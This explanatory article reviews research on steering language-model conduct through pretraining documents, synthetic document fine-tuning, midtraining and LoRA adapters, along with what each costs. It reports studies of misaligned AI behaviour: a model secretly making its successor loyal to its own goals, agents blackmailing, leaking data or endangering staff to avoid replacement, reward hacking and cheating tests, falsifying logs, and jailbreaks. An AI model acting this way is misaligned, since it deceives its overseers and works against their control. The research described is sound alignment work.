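The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor's training and can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the current model's own goals. Other questions cover deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. These showed an AI choosing well in a similar situation and gave its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

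| Training data for the base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding documents with good examples helped far more, and doing both gave results similar to adding the documents alone. A model trained on no discussion of AIs in dangerous situations has little basis for predicting how a good AI would act. The added documents provide that basis, often by describing an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

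All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs. The model with unchanged text still chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with good examples. A system prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless lowered these rates to 34% and 9%.

Without the prompt, the model with good examples got slightly worse during post-training, going from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice's team attributes this to the safety data, which covered dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the documents covered deception and loss of control. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs improved to 26.9%, better than the model with unchanged text. This may be because a model with a clear representation of bad conduct is easier to train away from it, but the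 researchers did not establish that explanation.

Adding the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and adding them only late in training lowered it to 47%. The model that received them throughout fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but did not score lower on instruction following. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be random.

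The test also used only two-option questions, each in a single exchange, and a model can pick the right option without behaving well over a long task with tools. The textbook questions show that the effect extended beyond scenarios in the documents, but they had the same format and covered similar risks. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

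### Early or late

If the documents work only when they are included from the start of pretraining, a developer has to retrain the model from scratch to use them. Tice and colleagues therefore tried adding them later. One model received about 500 million tokens of the documents during midtraining. Another finished midtraining without them, then went through continued pretraining on a billion tokens, half from the documents and half repeated from the midtraining data. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

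| When the documents were added | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Continued pretraining produced an improvement of 19.7 percentage points, compared with 21.7 from adding the documents throughout pretraining, and used less than a tenth of the documents. With the system prompt, the two methods' results were almost equal. This is the strongest evidence against full retraining to change a model's conduct, because a developer can apply continued pretraining to an existing model and try several versions of the documents.

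Adding documents later did not consistently work better. Midtraining came earlier than the continued pretraining and used the same quantity of documents, but much more of its effect disappeared in post-training. This loss could not be predicted from the base-model scores, because the model that received the documents in midtraining scored better than the one that received them throughout. A developer choosing when to add documents should therefore compare finished assistants. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a more persistent effect when added late. Adding them by continued pretraining left the finished assistant at 45.7%, compared with 26.9% when the same kind of documents were added throughout.

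Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that safety interventions had larger benefits when they started before the end of pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data taught a model to handle harmful material, but not how an AI should act when given power. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and in some versions inserted a special warning token into harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. One model received only safe text throughout pretraining.

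The best point to introduce the safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models were usually safest when the safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Sam's team also used SafeBeam, a procedure that develops ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly drops those most likely to continue with the warning token. Under SafeBeam, models trained on the safety data from the start usually complied with the fewest harmful requests, probably because they had more time to learn what the token marked. However, starting at 20% or 60% worked better in a test with jailbreaks optimised against each model.

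The timing of the safety data made the clearest difference after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals. With ordinary sampling, the models that kept their refusals best had started the safety data about 20% of the way through training. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules, but they did not test this explanation.

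These results conflict less with those of Tice's team than they seem to. Sam and colleagues started adding safety data no later than 60% of the way through training, which left at least 240 billion tokens of training on a mixture that included it, whereas Tice's continued pretraining lasted one billion tokens. Sam and colleagues never tried adding the data only at the very end. They also measured refusals of harmful requests, often after further fine-tuning, while Tice's team measured choices in scenarios close to the added documents. A developer whose customers will fine-tune the model therefore has more reason to follow Sam's evidence, while one who controls all of post-training has more reason to try continued pretraining first.

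A better-matched comparison of early and late training does favour an early start for broad values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant, guided by a written constitution, responds in the first person to the text so far. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in midtraining.

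The model with early comments made fewer risky choices on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The difference was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for those with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion. Midtraining worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks. Tice's questions closely resembled the added documents, which may be why adding them late in training was enough. Applying values to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer exposure.

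Minder's result comes only from small models. The researchers read the models' choices from the probabilities assigned to each option, and they tested no reinforcement learning. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training examples written in the same voice as the comments. When the examples used the original answers from public datasets instead, the early comments made little difference on the dilemmas.

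### Synthetic documents for an existing base model

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the developer writes a short account of the fact, rule or character to teach. A language model turns the account into thousands of documents of different types, for different readers. The developer then trains the target model to predict every token in these documents, often mixing in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Finally, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning to teach or reteach the model to hold a conversation.

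For the agreeable assistant, the documents might include a newspaper profile of an AI that tells a chef her food-safety rule is out of date, or a training manual that explains why false reassurance harms patients. The wording needs care because models can learn the wrong lesson from documents containing negations, according to evidence cited in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). A thousand articles repeating "It is false that knuckle cracking causes arthritis" might therefore strengthen the myth. It would be safer to repeat "Knuckle cracking leaves the joints healthy".

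Anthropic used SDF to teach Claude its constitution. Kutasov's team combined documents about the constitution with stories about AIs that follow it, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and described what the characters were thinking. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

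Fiction helped less in some experiments than in others. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about specific dangerous choices. Most of a novel's text is about plot and scenery, and a small model may not apply a lesson from a story set on the Mississippi to an AI in a data centre. Anthropic's stories were more directly about conduct, and its models were much more capable.

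Anthropic also compared training on documents with training on chat examples that contained the same information. To make the chats, the team asked Claude to invent a question that a lightly reworded version of each document would answer. They then trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but results were closer on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model has learned most of its facts from documents, and that chats containing unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up, rather than that the claims are true.

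In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) also found that documents worked better, but their evidence is less convincing. To teach concern for animals, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents and another on questions and answers, with about 2,500 examples each. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, and the other scored 40.4%. But the documents were much longer, providing 5.12 million relevant tokens compared with 0.19 million for the questions and answers. This difference in the amount of text could account for much of the gap in scores.

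### Documents that explain the examples

Training on documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured American positions on economics and culture.

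The agreeable assistant's examples are ambiguous in the same way. A model trained on corrected medical myths could learn a general respect for truth, a rule about medicine, or a tendency to contradict people. Training it on documents that explain why an honest assistant corrects mistakes would make the first more likely.

Li's team then tried the method on scenarios where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The documents explained a written policy on self-preservation, and the later examples were ordinary single-turn chats that followed the policy.

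| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. That advantage can shrink with more examples. When the team trained Qwen3-32B on a very large set of examples with written reasoning, its rate of misconduct approached zero with or without the documents.

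The content of the policy also mattered. After training on a policy that stated only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Splitting the rules into more detailed ones reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind them reduced it to 2%. This agrees with Kutasov's finding that examples work better when they include good reasons.

### What survives reinforcement learning

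Anthropic's constitution documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, while the other three had also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three had also received carefully written examples of good conduct or of answers about Claude's values. They then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. The advantage of the documents and examples lasted throughout the run, on both the blackmail tests and the broader automated assessment.

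OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less persistence. OpenAI trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice's team. One copy received documents about well-behaved AIs, a second received ones about badly behaved AIs, and a third received neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

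On the two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did not do consistently better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set, so simply making AI conduct more prominent may have helped. On tests with tools, which included chances to falsify logs and cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

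Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct during reinforcement learning, which could reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI rewarded only correct answers. OpenAI's documents described isolated scenarios, while Anthropic's described one character and the reasons for its values. Neither team tested these differences separately. A developer can expect documents to support later training towards the same goal, but has little evidence that their effects last through long training with rewards unrelated to conduct.

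The effect of training on documents may also depend on the algorithm used afterwards. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and others on unrelated text. They then trained both groups on assignments where the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, and tested them on assignments where the two differed. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma-4-26B-A4B followed the charter 34 percentage points more often if it had trained on the charter documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

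### Small amounts of conflicting data

The dispatcher experiments also show that a small amount of later data can undo the effect of documents. Baines's team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens that included the charter documents, then on 8,192 example assignments that fitted both motives. The model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the motives conflicted. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

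Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. Both versions could recite the charter and said at about the same rate that they preferred following rules to making a profit. For the agreeable assistant, the comparable risk is that the fine-tuning data contains a few hundred customer-service transcripts in which staff politely go along with a customer's mistake. The assistant might still describe itself as truthful while agreeing that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Checking the data for such transcripts should come before generating millions of tokens of documents, since it costs less.

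Documents also did not reliably teach rules that no later example demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples used only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the rates were 37% and 26%. These gains were smaller when the documents contained general descriptions of the two rules instead of worked examples. The documents help most when the fine-tuning examples teach the same thing.

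Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained models on either documents about animals or questions and answers, then fine-tuned them on general instruction data. After 2,500 instruction examples, the models trained on documents scored 47.9% and those trained on questions and answers scored 41.7%. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and no longer differed significantly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a model that was already an assistant, while Tice's team added documents to a base model's training, which may partly explain why the effects Tice's team found lasted longer.

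Training on documents is particularly ineffective at changing an association that the model has already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent reward hacking from making a model misaligned more broadly. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat the tests.

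The cheating still made the model misaligned, and more so than a model that had never trained on the documents. Average misalignment scores across repeated runs were 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Inoculation prompting with a similar message did prevent the cheating from leading to misalignment. In a separate test, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, which the model had no reason to associate with it before. So documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one, and a model's answers about its beliefs do not show which has happened.

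### Elasticity

The effects of fine-tuning can also fade because a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency that Ji and colleagues called elasticity in 2025. Tice and colleagues summarise that work as finding that language models resist further training and revert towards their pretraining tendencies, and that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh add that, in the same work, further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust.

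Elasticity is a reason to change the base model, but mainly by changing the bulk of its data. A few million tokens of documents at the end of training are a tiny amount compared with hundreds of billions of tokens of web text. The documents look like pretraining text, but their quantity is closer to that of fine-tuning data, so it is not surprising that later examples can reverse their effect.

Minder and colleagues partly tested this by training their finished assistants further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models followed the constitution less well afterwards, but those that had learned its values from the start of pretraining still followed it better than the others. Refusals held up much less well. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and learning the values early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of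 the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Repeating a little safety data during later training is a far easier way to preserve refusals than pretraining a new model.

### Removing knowledge by filtering

Developers have the strongest reason to train a new base model when they want to keep certain information out of it. Training a model to refuse questions about making a biological weapon leaves the information in its weights, and a jailbreak or further fine-tuning can still elicit it.

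*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removes such material from the pretraining data instead. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject. O'Brien's team presents filtering as a safeguard against tampering with models whose weights are public. An attacker who gets past a filtered model's refusals finds little to retrieve and would have to add the missing knowledge through further training.

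The filter has to run before pretraining, so a developer cannot apply this method to a finished model. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. A filter that is too broad may remove biology that doctors and researchers need. Filtering suits a narrow body of specialist knowledge that few legitimate users would miss.

Filtering the pretraining data is a poorer way to improve a model's conduct. Sam and colleagues found that models trained only on safe text were generally less safe under ordinary sampling than models given harmful material partway through pretraining, along with an explanation of the danger. A model needs some knowledge of harm to recognise a harmful request. Likewise, if the developer removed every mention of the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the assistant might have no basis for correcting a user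 who brought it up. It would be more useful to include pages that state the myth and then explain what studies found.

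## What each route costs, from adapters to a new base model

Pretraining a new base model takes more than a hundred thousand times as much computation as fine-tuning an existing one on a small set of good examples. A developer can estimate the difference in advance with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

An operation is one multiplication or addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains the 6 in the rule. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the network and does this twice more per weight, once to pass the error to earlier layers and once to work out how the weight should change, which adds four more operations. The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, which can add many operations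 when texts are long. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, only the weights in use count.

### One model, four training runs

For each base model that Tice and colleagues trained, the rule gives 6 × 6.9 billion weights × 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. They report that each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 316 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its theoretical maximum. That is a normal rate for training, so the estimate is consistent with the reported hours.

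The table applies the same rate to smaller runs on the same model. The 4 billion figure is the number of tokens Tice's team used for supervised fine-tuning of each base model, and the 3 million figure is the number of tokens in Anthropic's difficult-advice set.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 |
| General supervised fine-tuning | 4 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 145 |
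| Continued pretraining on documents | 1 billion | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 36 |
| Small fine-tuning set | 3 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 |

Continued pretraining takes 1/550 of the computation of a new base model, and training on the small set takes about 1/180,000, or less than seven minutes on one H100. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the base model costs $40,000, continued pretraining $73 and the small set 22 cents. Continued pretraining improved Tice's finished assistants nearly as much as adding documents throughout pretraining, so spending the extra $39,927 on a new base model would have improved them little further.

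The 36 hours are not the whole price, though, because the general supervised fine-tuning that has to follow takes four times as long.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only training, not producing the text to train on. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights writes the small fine-tuning set, generating four tokens of drafts and revisions for every token kept. Generating a token needs only the forward step, at two operations per weight, so the writing takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 20 times as many as the training. This is still little computation, which is a reason to do plenty of rewriting. The two amounts are closer for documents, where a model with 32 billion weights would need about three-quarters as much computation to write half a billion tokens as the continued pretraining uses.

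Human labelling takes time rather than computation. At a minute each, 30,000 comparisons would take 500 hours, not counting the time to train the labellers and check their work. Expert-built tasks for reinforcement learning can cost much more. According to 许 (Xu) in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimate that a single high-quality software engineering task now sells for more than $10,000. The analysts expect AI laboratories to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026.

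Reinforcement learning adds rollouts and grading. For each token, the model uses two operations per weight to generate it and six to train on it, or eight in total. For the agreeable assistant, 500 prompts with 16 replies of 300 tokens each come to 2.4 million tokens. Generating and training on them once takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations with the 6.9-billion-weight model, almost the same as for the small fine-tuning set. But a judge with 70 billion weights that reads every reply once uses two and a half times as much computation as the assistant. Applying a rubric one criterion at a time can multiply the judge's computation further.

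Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Repeating the work widens the gap between methods, since training on twenty versions of the small fine-tuning set would take about two hours on one chip, while training twenty base models would take 400,000 hours. A developer who can afford only one attempt at a base model has to get the data right without seeing the result first, and can't tell whether an improvement is real or due to chance.

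A new base model has different weights, so the developer also has to repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and rerun every safety test. The reward model may need replacing too, since Malik's team found that some reward models built from a different model than the policy produced clearly worse results. Tice's team could repeat its supervised fine-tuning with less than 1% of the computation used in a base training run, but a laboratory that trains a dozen specialist models by reinforcement learning has far more to repeat.

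### How an adapter works

LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning by leaving the original weights alone. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% of the number in W. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The constant α, which Thinking Machines Lab set to 32, scales the adapter's effect. Dividing α by r makes the best step size nearly independent of the rank.

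LoRA reduces the number of operations by a smaller proportion than the number of trained weights. Every token still passes through the whole network, and the error still travels back through it. LoRA skips only the calculation of how each original weight should change, so it still needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. It saves a smaller share in reinforcement learning, where each token that the model writes and then trains on takes about six operations per weight instead of eight, and the judge needs as much computation as before.

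Saving memory is the better reason to use an adapter. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes in the 16-bit format usually used to run it. For every weight, full fine-tuning also stores a gradient (the direction in which to change the weight) and two running averages, which add another 96 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Full fine-tuning therefore usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold a single copy of the original model and many adapters, so a company could offer a plain-spoken assistant and a gentle one without keeping two full models in memory.

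### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Researchers had disagreed about how much worse LoRA performs than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with both methods, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate, or step size, separately for each. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same speed. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling after that, but each further example reduced it less.

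Part of LoRA's poor reputation comes from using the wrong learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* notes that people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA, then conclude that the method works badly. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and a formula fitted to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the company suggests a ratio of about 15. It has no adequate theory to explain why the best rates differ by this much.

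The second is where the adapter goes. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter with 250 million weights in the attention matrices did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward layers, so adapter size does not explain the difference.

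LoRA still lost more performance than full fine-tuning did with large batches, where each update averages over many examples, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods worked best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem.

### When an adapter is too small

An adapter runs out of capacity when the data contain more information than its weights can store. Earlier research found that a neural network can store about two bits per weight, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The loss on typical training text is about one bit per token, so memorising the text takes at most about that much storage. As a rough rule for supervised fine-tuning, the *LoRA Primer* therefore recommends an adapter with at least as many weights as there are response tokens in the data.

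For Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on all layers has about 2.7 million weights per unit of rank. Rank 32, the default in the company's training service, gives nearly 90 million weights, far more than the agreeable assistant's developer would need for 3 million tokens of corrections. Rank 256 gives 700 million, which is still too few for continued pretraining on a billion tokens, because the model learns to predict every token of a document and not only the responses. The rule also fits the result of teaching Qwen3-8B a company's internal documents, where an adapter learned less than full fine-tuning did. Adapters are therefore better suited to examples of behaviour than to large bodies of new text.

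The estimate is conservative because it includes all the capacity needed to reproduce the data word for word. Much of that capacity goes to the writer's phrasing, which the developer may not want the model to learn. It is still unclear how much capacity the useful part needs.

### One bit per rollout

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout was. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. The score carries a full bit if the model passes half the time, about 0.47 bits on average if it passes 10% of the time, and no information if it never passes.

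Thinking Machines Lab derives this from how the algorithm updates the weights. In the simplest version, each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the text the model wrote and the probability it gave that text. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so an update cannot contain more information about the reward than the advantage does.

The company's run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At no more than one bit per rollout, that provides at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, at rank 1, has 3 million weights, almost ten times that number, and it reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning also progressed almost identically, including on unseen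 AIME problems, and both kinds of model learned to go back and check their work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which provide at most 5.3 million bits, and the company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The limit applies only to algorithms that use one score per rollout in this way. A rubric with eight possible scores could provide up to three bits. On-policy distillation scores every token and can provide many more, so its adapters may need a higher rank. The argument limits how much there is to learn but does not guarantee that a small adapter will learn it, so the experiments matter more than the arithmetic.

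### Equal scores, different weights

Two models can get the same reward and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce. They split each matrix into its singular vectors, the separate directions in which it acts on its input, ranked by strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions resembled those of the original model. LoRA added strong new directions, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

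LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, but its forgetting was concentrated in the intruder dimensions. When the researchers weakened those dimensions after training, the model became significantly better at predicting pretraining text and lost very little performance on the new task. When they trained models on several tasks in turn, the intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA models tended to do worse than the fully fine-tuned ones.

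This is compatible with the results of Thinking Machines Lab, which measured how well the models learned the trained task, but it means that matching scores on that task are no evidence about anything else. A developer who corrects the assistant's agreeableness one month and its tone the next would do better to train a single new adapter on both sets of examples, starting from the original weights, than to train one adapter on top of another. Retraining costs little and avoids the accumulation.

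Later replications support the original claim within its limits. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 500 steps. A rank-1 adapter with ten times the learning rate followed the same reward curve as full fine-tuning and used significantly less memory. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that adapters on Qwen3-4B matched full fine-tuning when data were limited, and that their best learning rate was again about ten times higher. In its supervised runs, lower ranks needed lower learning rates, so the best rate depends partly on rank.

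None of these replications tested a change in conduct. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think a small adapter would be enough to produce one, because even a rank-1 adapter could make a model misbehave broadly.

### Why post-training is no longer the cheap stage

A small fine-tuning run takes little compute, but at the largest developers post-training now takes more than pretraining. In the November 2026 talk on open post-training, Lambert showed a chart of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

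The chart comes from SemiAnalysis, and Lambert took it from a report on the news site OfficeChai. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and neither company has published such a breakdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, which allows a rough check. The chart's 62% for all training at the end of 2026 is higher, but it covers a later date and a second company. The evidence supports the direction of the change much better than the exact percentages.

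Pretraining can grow even as its share of compute shrinks. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the two companies' combined compute grew threefold a year over the period of the chart, it grew about 20-fold in total. Pretraining compute would then have roughly doubled, while post-training compute grew more than 200-fold.

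Much of that growth comes from longer rollouts. Lambert cites Microsoft AI, which timed a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one step in which the model acts or replies.

| Type of task | Median time per rollout | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
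| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

With a pass-or-fail reward, the 93-minute software task still yields at most one bit of information. Lambert thinks rollouts of an hour or more probably contain millions of tokens. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had each contained a million tokens, and the model had been the size of Tice's, the reinforcement learning would have taken about 13 times as many operations as pretraining and midtraining. Long rollouts also fill the chips' memory, because the model has to keep a record of all the earlier tokens. Model judges use additional compute, and so does monitoring the models' reasoning for misconduct, which OpenAI put at about 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models.

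Smaller developers face the same costs. Alibaba's reinforcement learning run on an 8-billion-parameter model used 17,920 GPU hours, nearly as many as Tice's team used to train an entire base model of similar size. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Lambert compares full post-training at the frontier to pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach for most researchers.

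### How far one base model can go

Large developers have often changed a model's abilities without replacing its base. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came entirely from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs in the same period.

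Reinforcement learning on an older base model can improve capability more than pretraining a better one, according to figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal that laboratories use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, to limit the pace of development. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a better base, with a loss of about 0.876, and scored 137, which was above GPT-4o but below o1 and o3, whose gains came from reinforcement learning on the older base.

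The same note says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, well below most outside estimates. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic clarified on Twitter that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

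A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 4,400 times the size of one of Tice's. At the same efficiency and price, it would take 88 million H100 hours and cost about $180 million. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, according to You, is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the run would be less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving users, experiments and models still in development. The 55% in the SemiAnalysis chart also includes the experiments and failed runs behind a released model, so it is not the cost of post-training that model alone.

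## Working through a choice of method and stage

The developer of the agreeable assistant can choose a remedy by answering a series of questions, starting with those that take the least effort. The figures given for this assistant are invented for illustration.

The developer needs a test before any training. Suppose it contains 200 false claims and 200 true ones about medicine, invoices, history and code, some in chats and some in documents for editing. A model judge, given the right answer for each claim, checks whether the assistant corrects the false claims and accepts the true ones. Before training, the assistant corrects 10% of the false claims and accepts 98% of the true ones.

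### Does a different prompt fix it?

The developer adds an instruction to the system prompt: "Check the user's claims and correct any false ones before you help." The share of false claims the assistant corrects rises to 60%, and the share of true claims it accepts slips to 96%. More work is needed because the target for corrections is 95% and customers write their own system prompts for this assistant.

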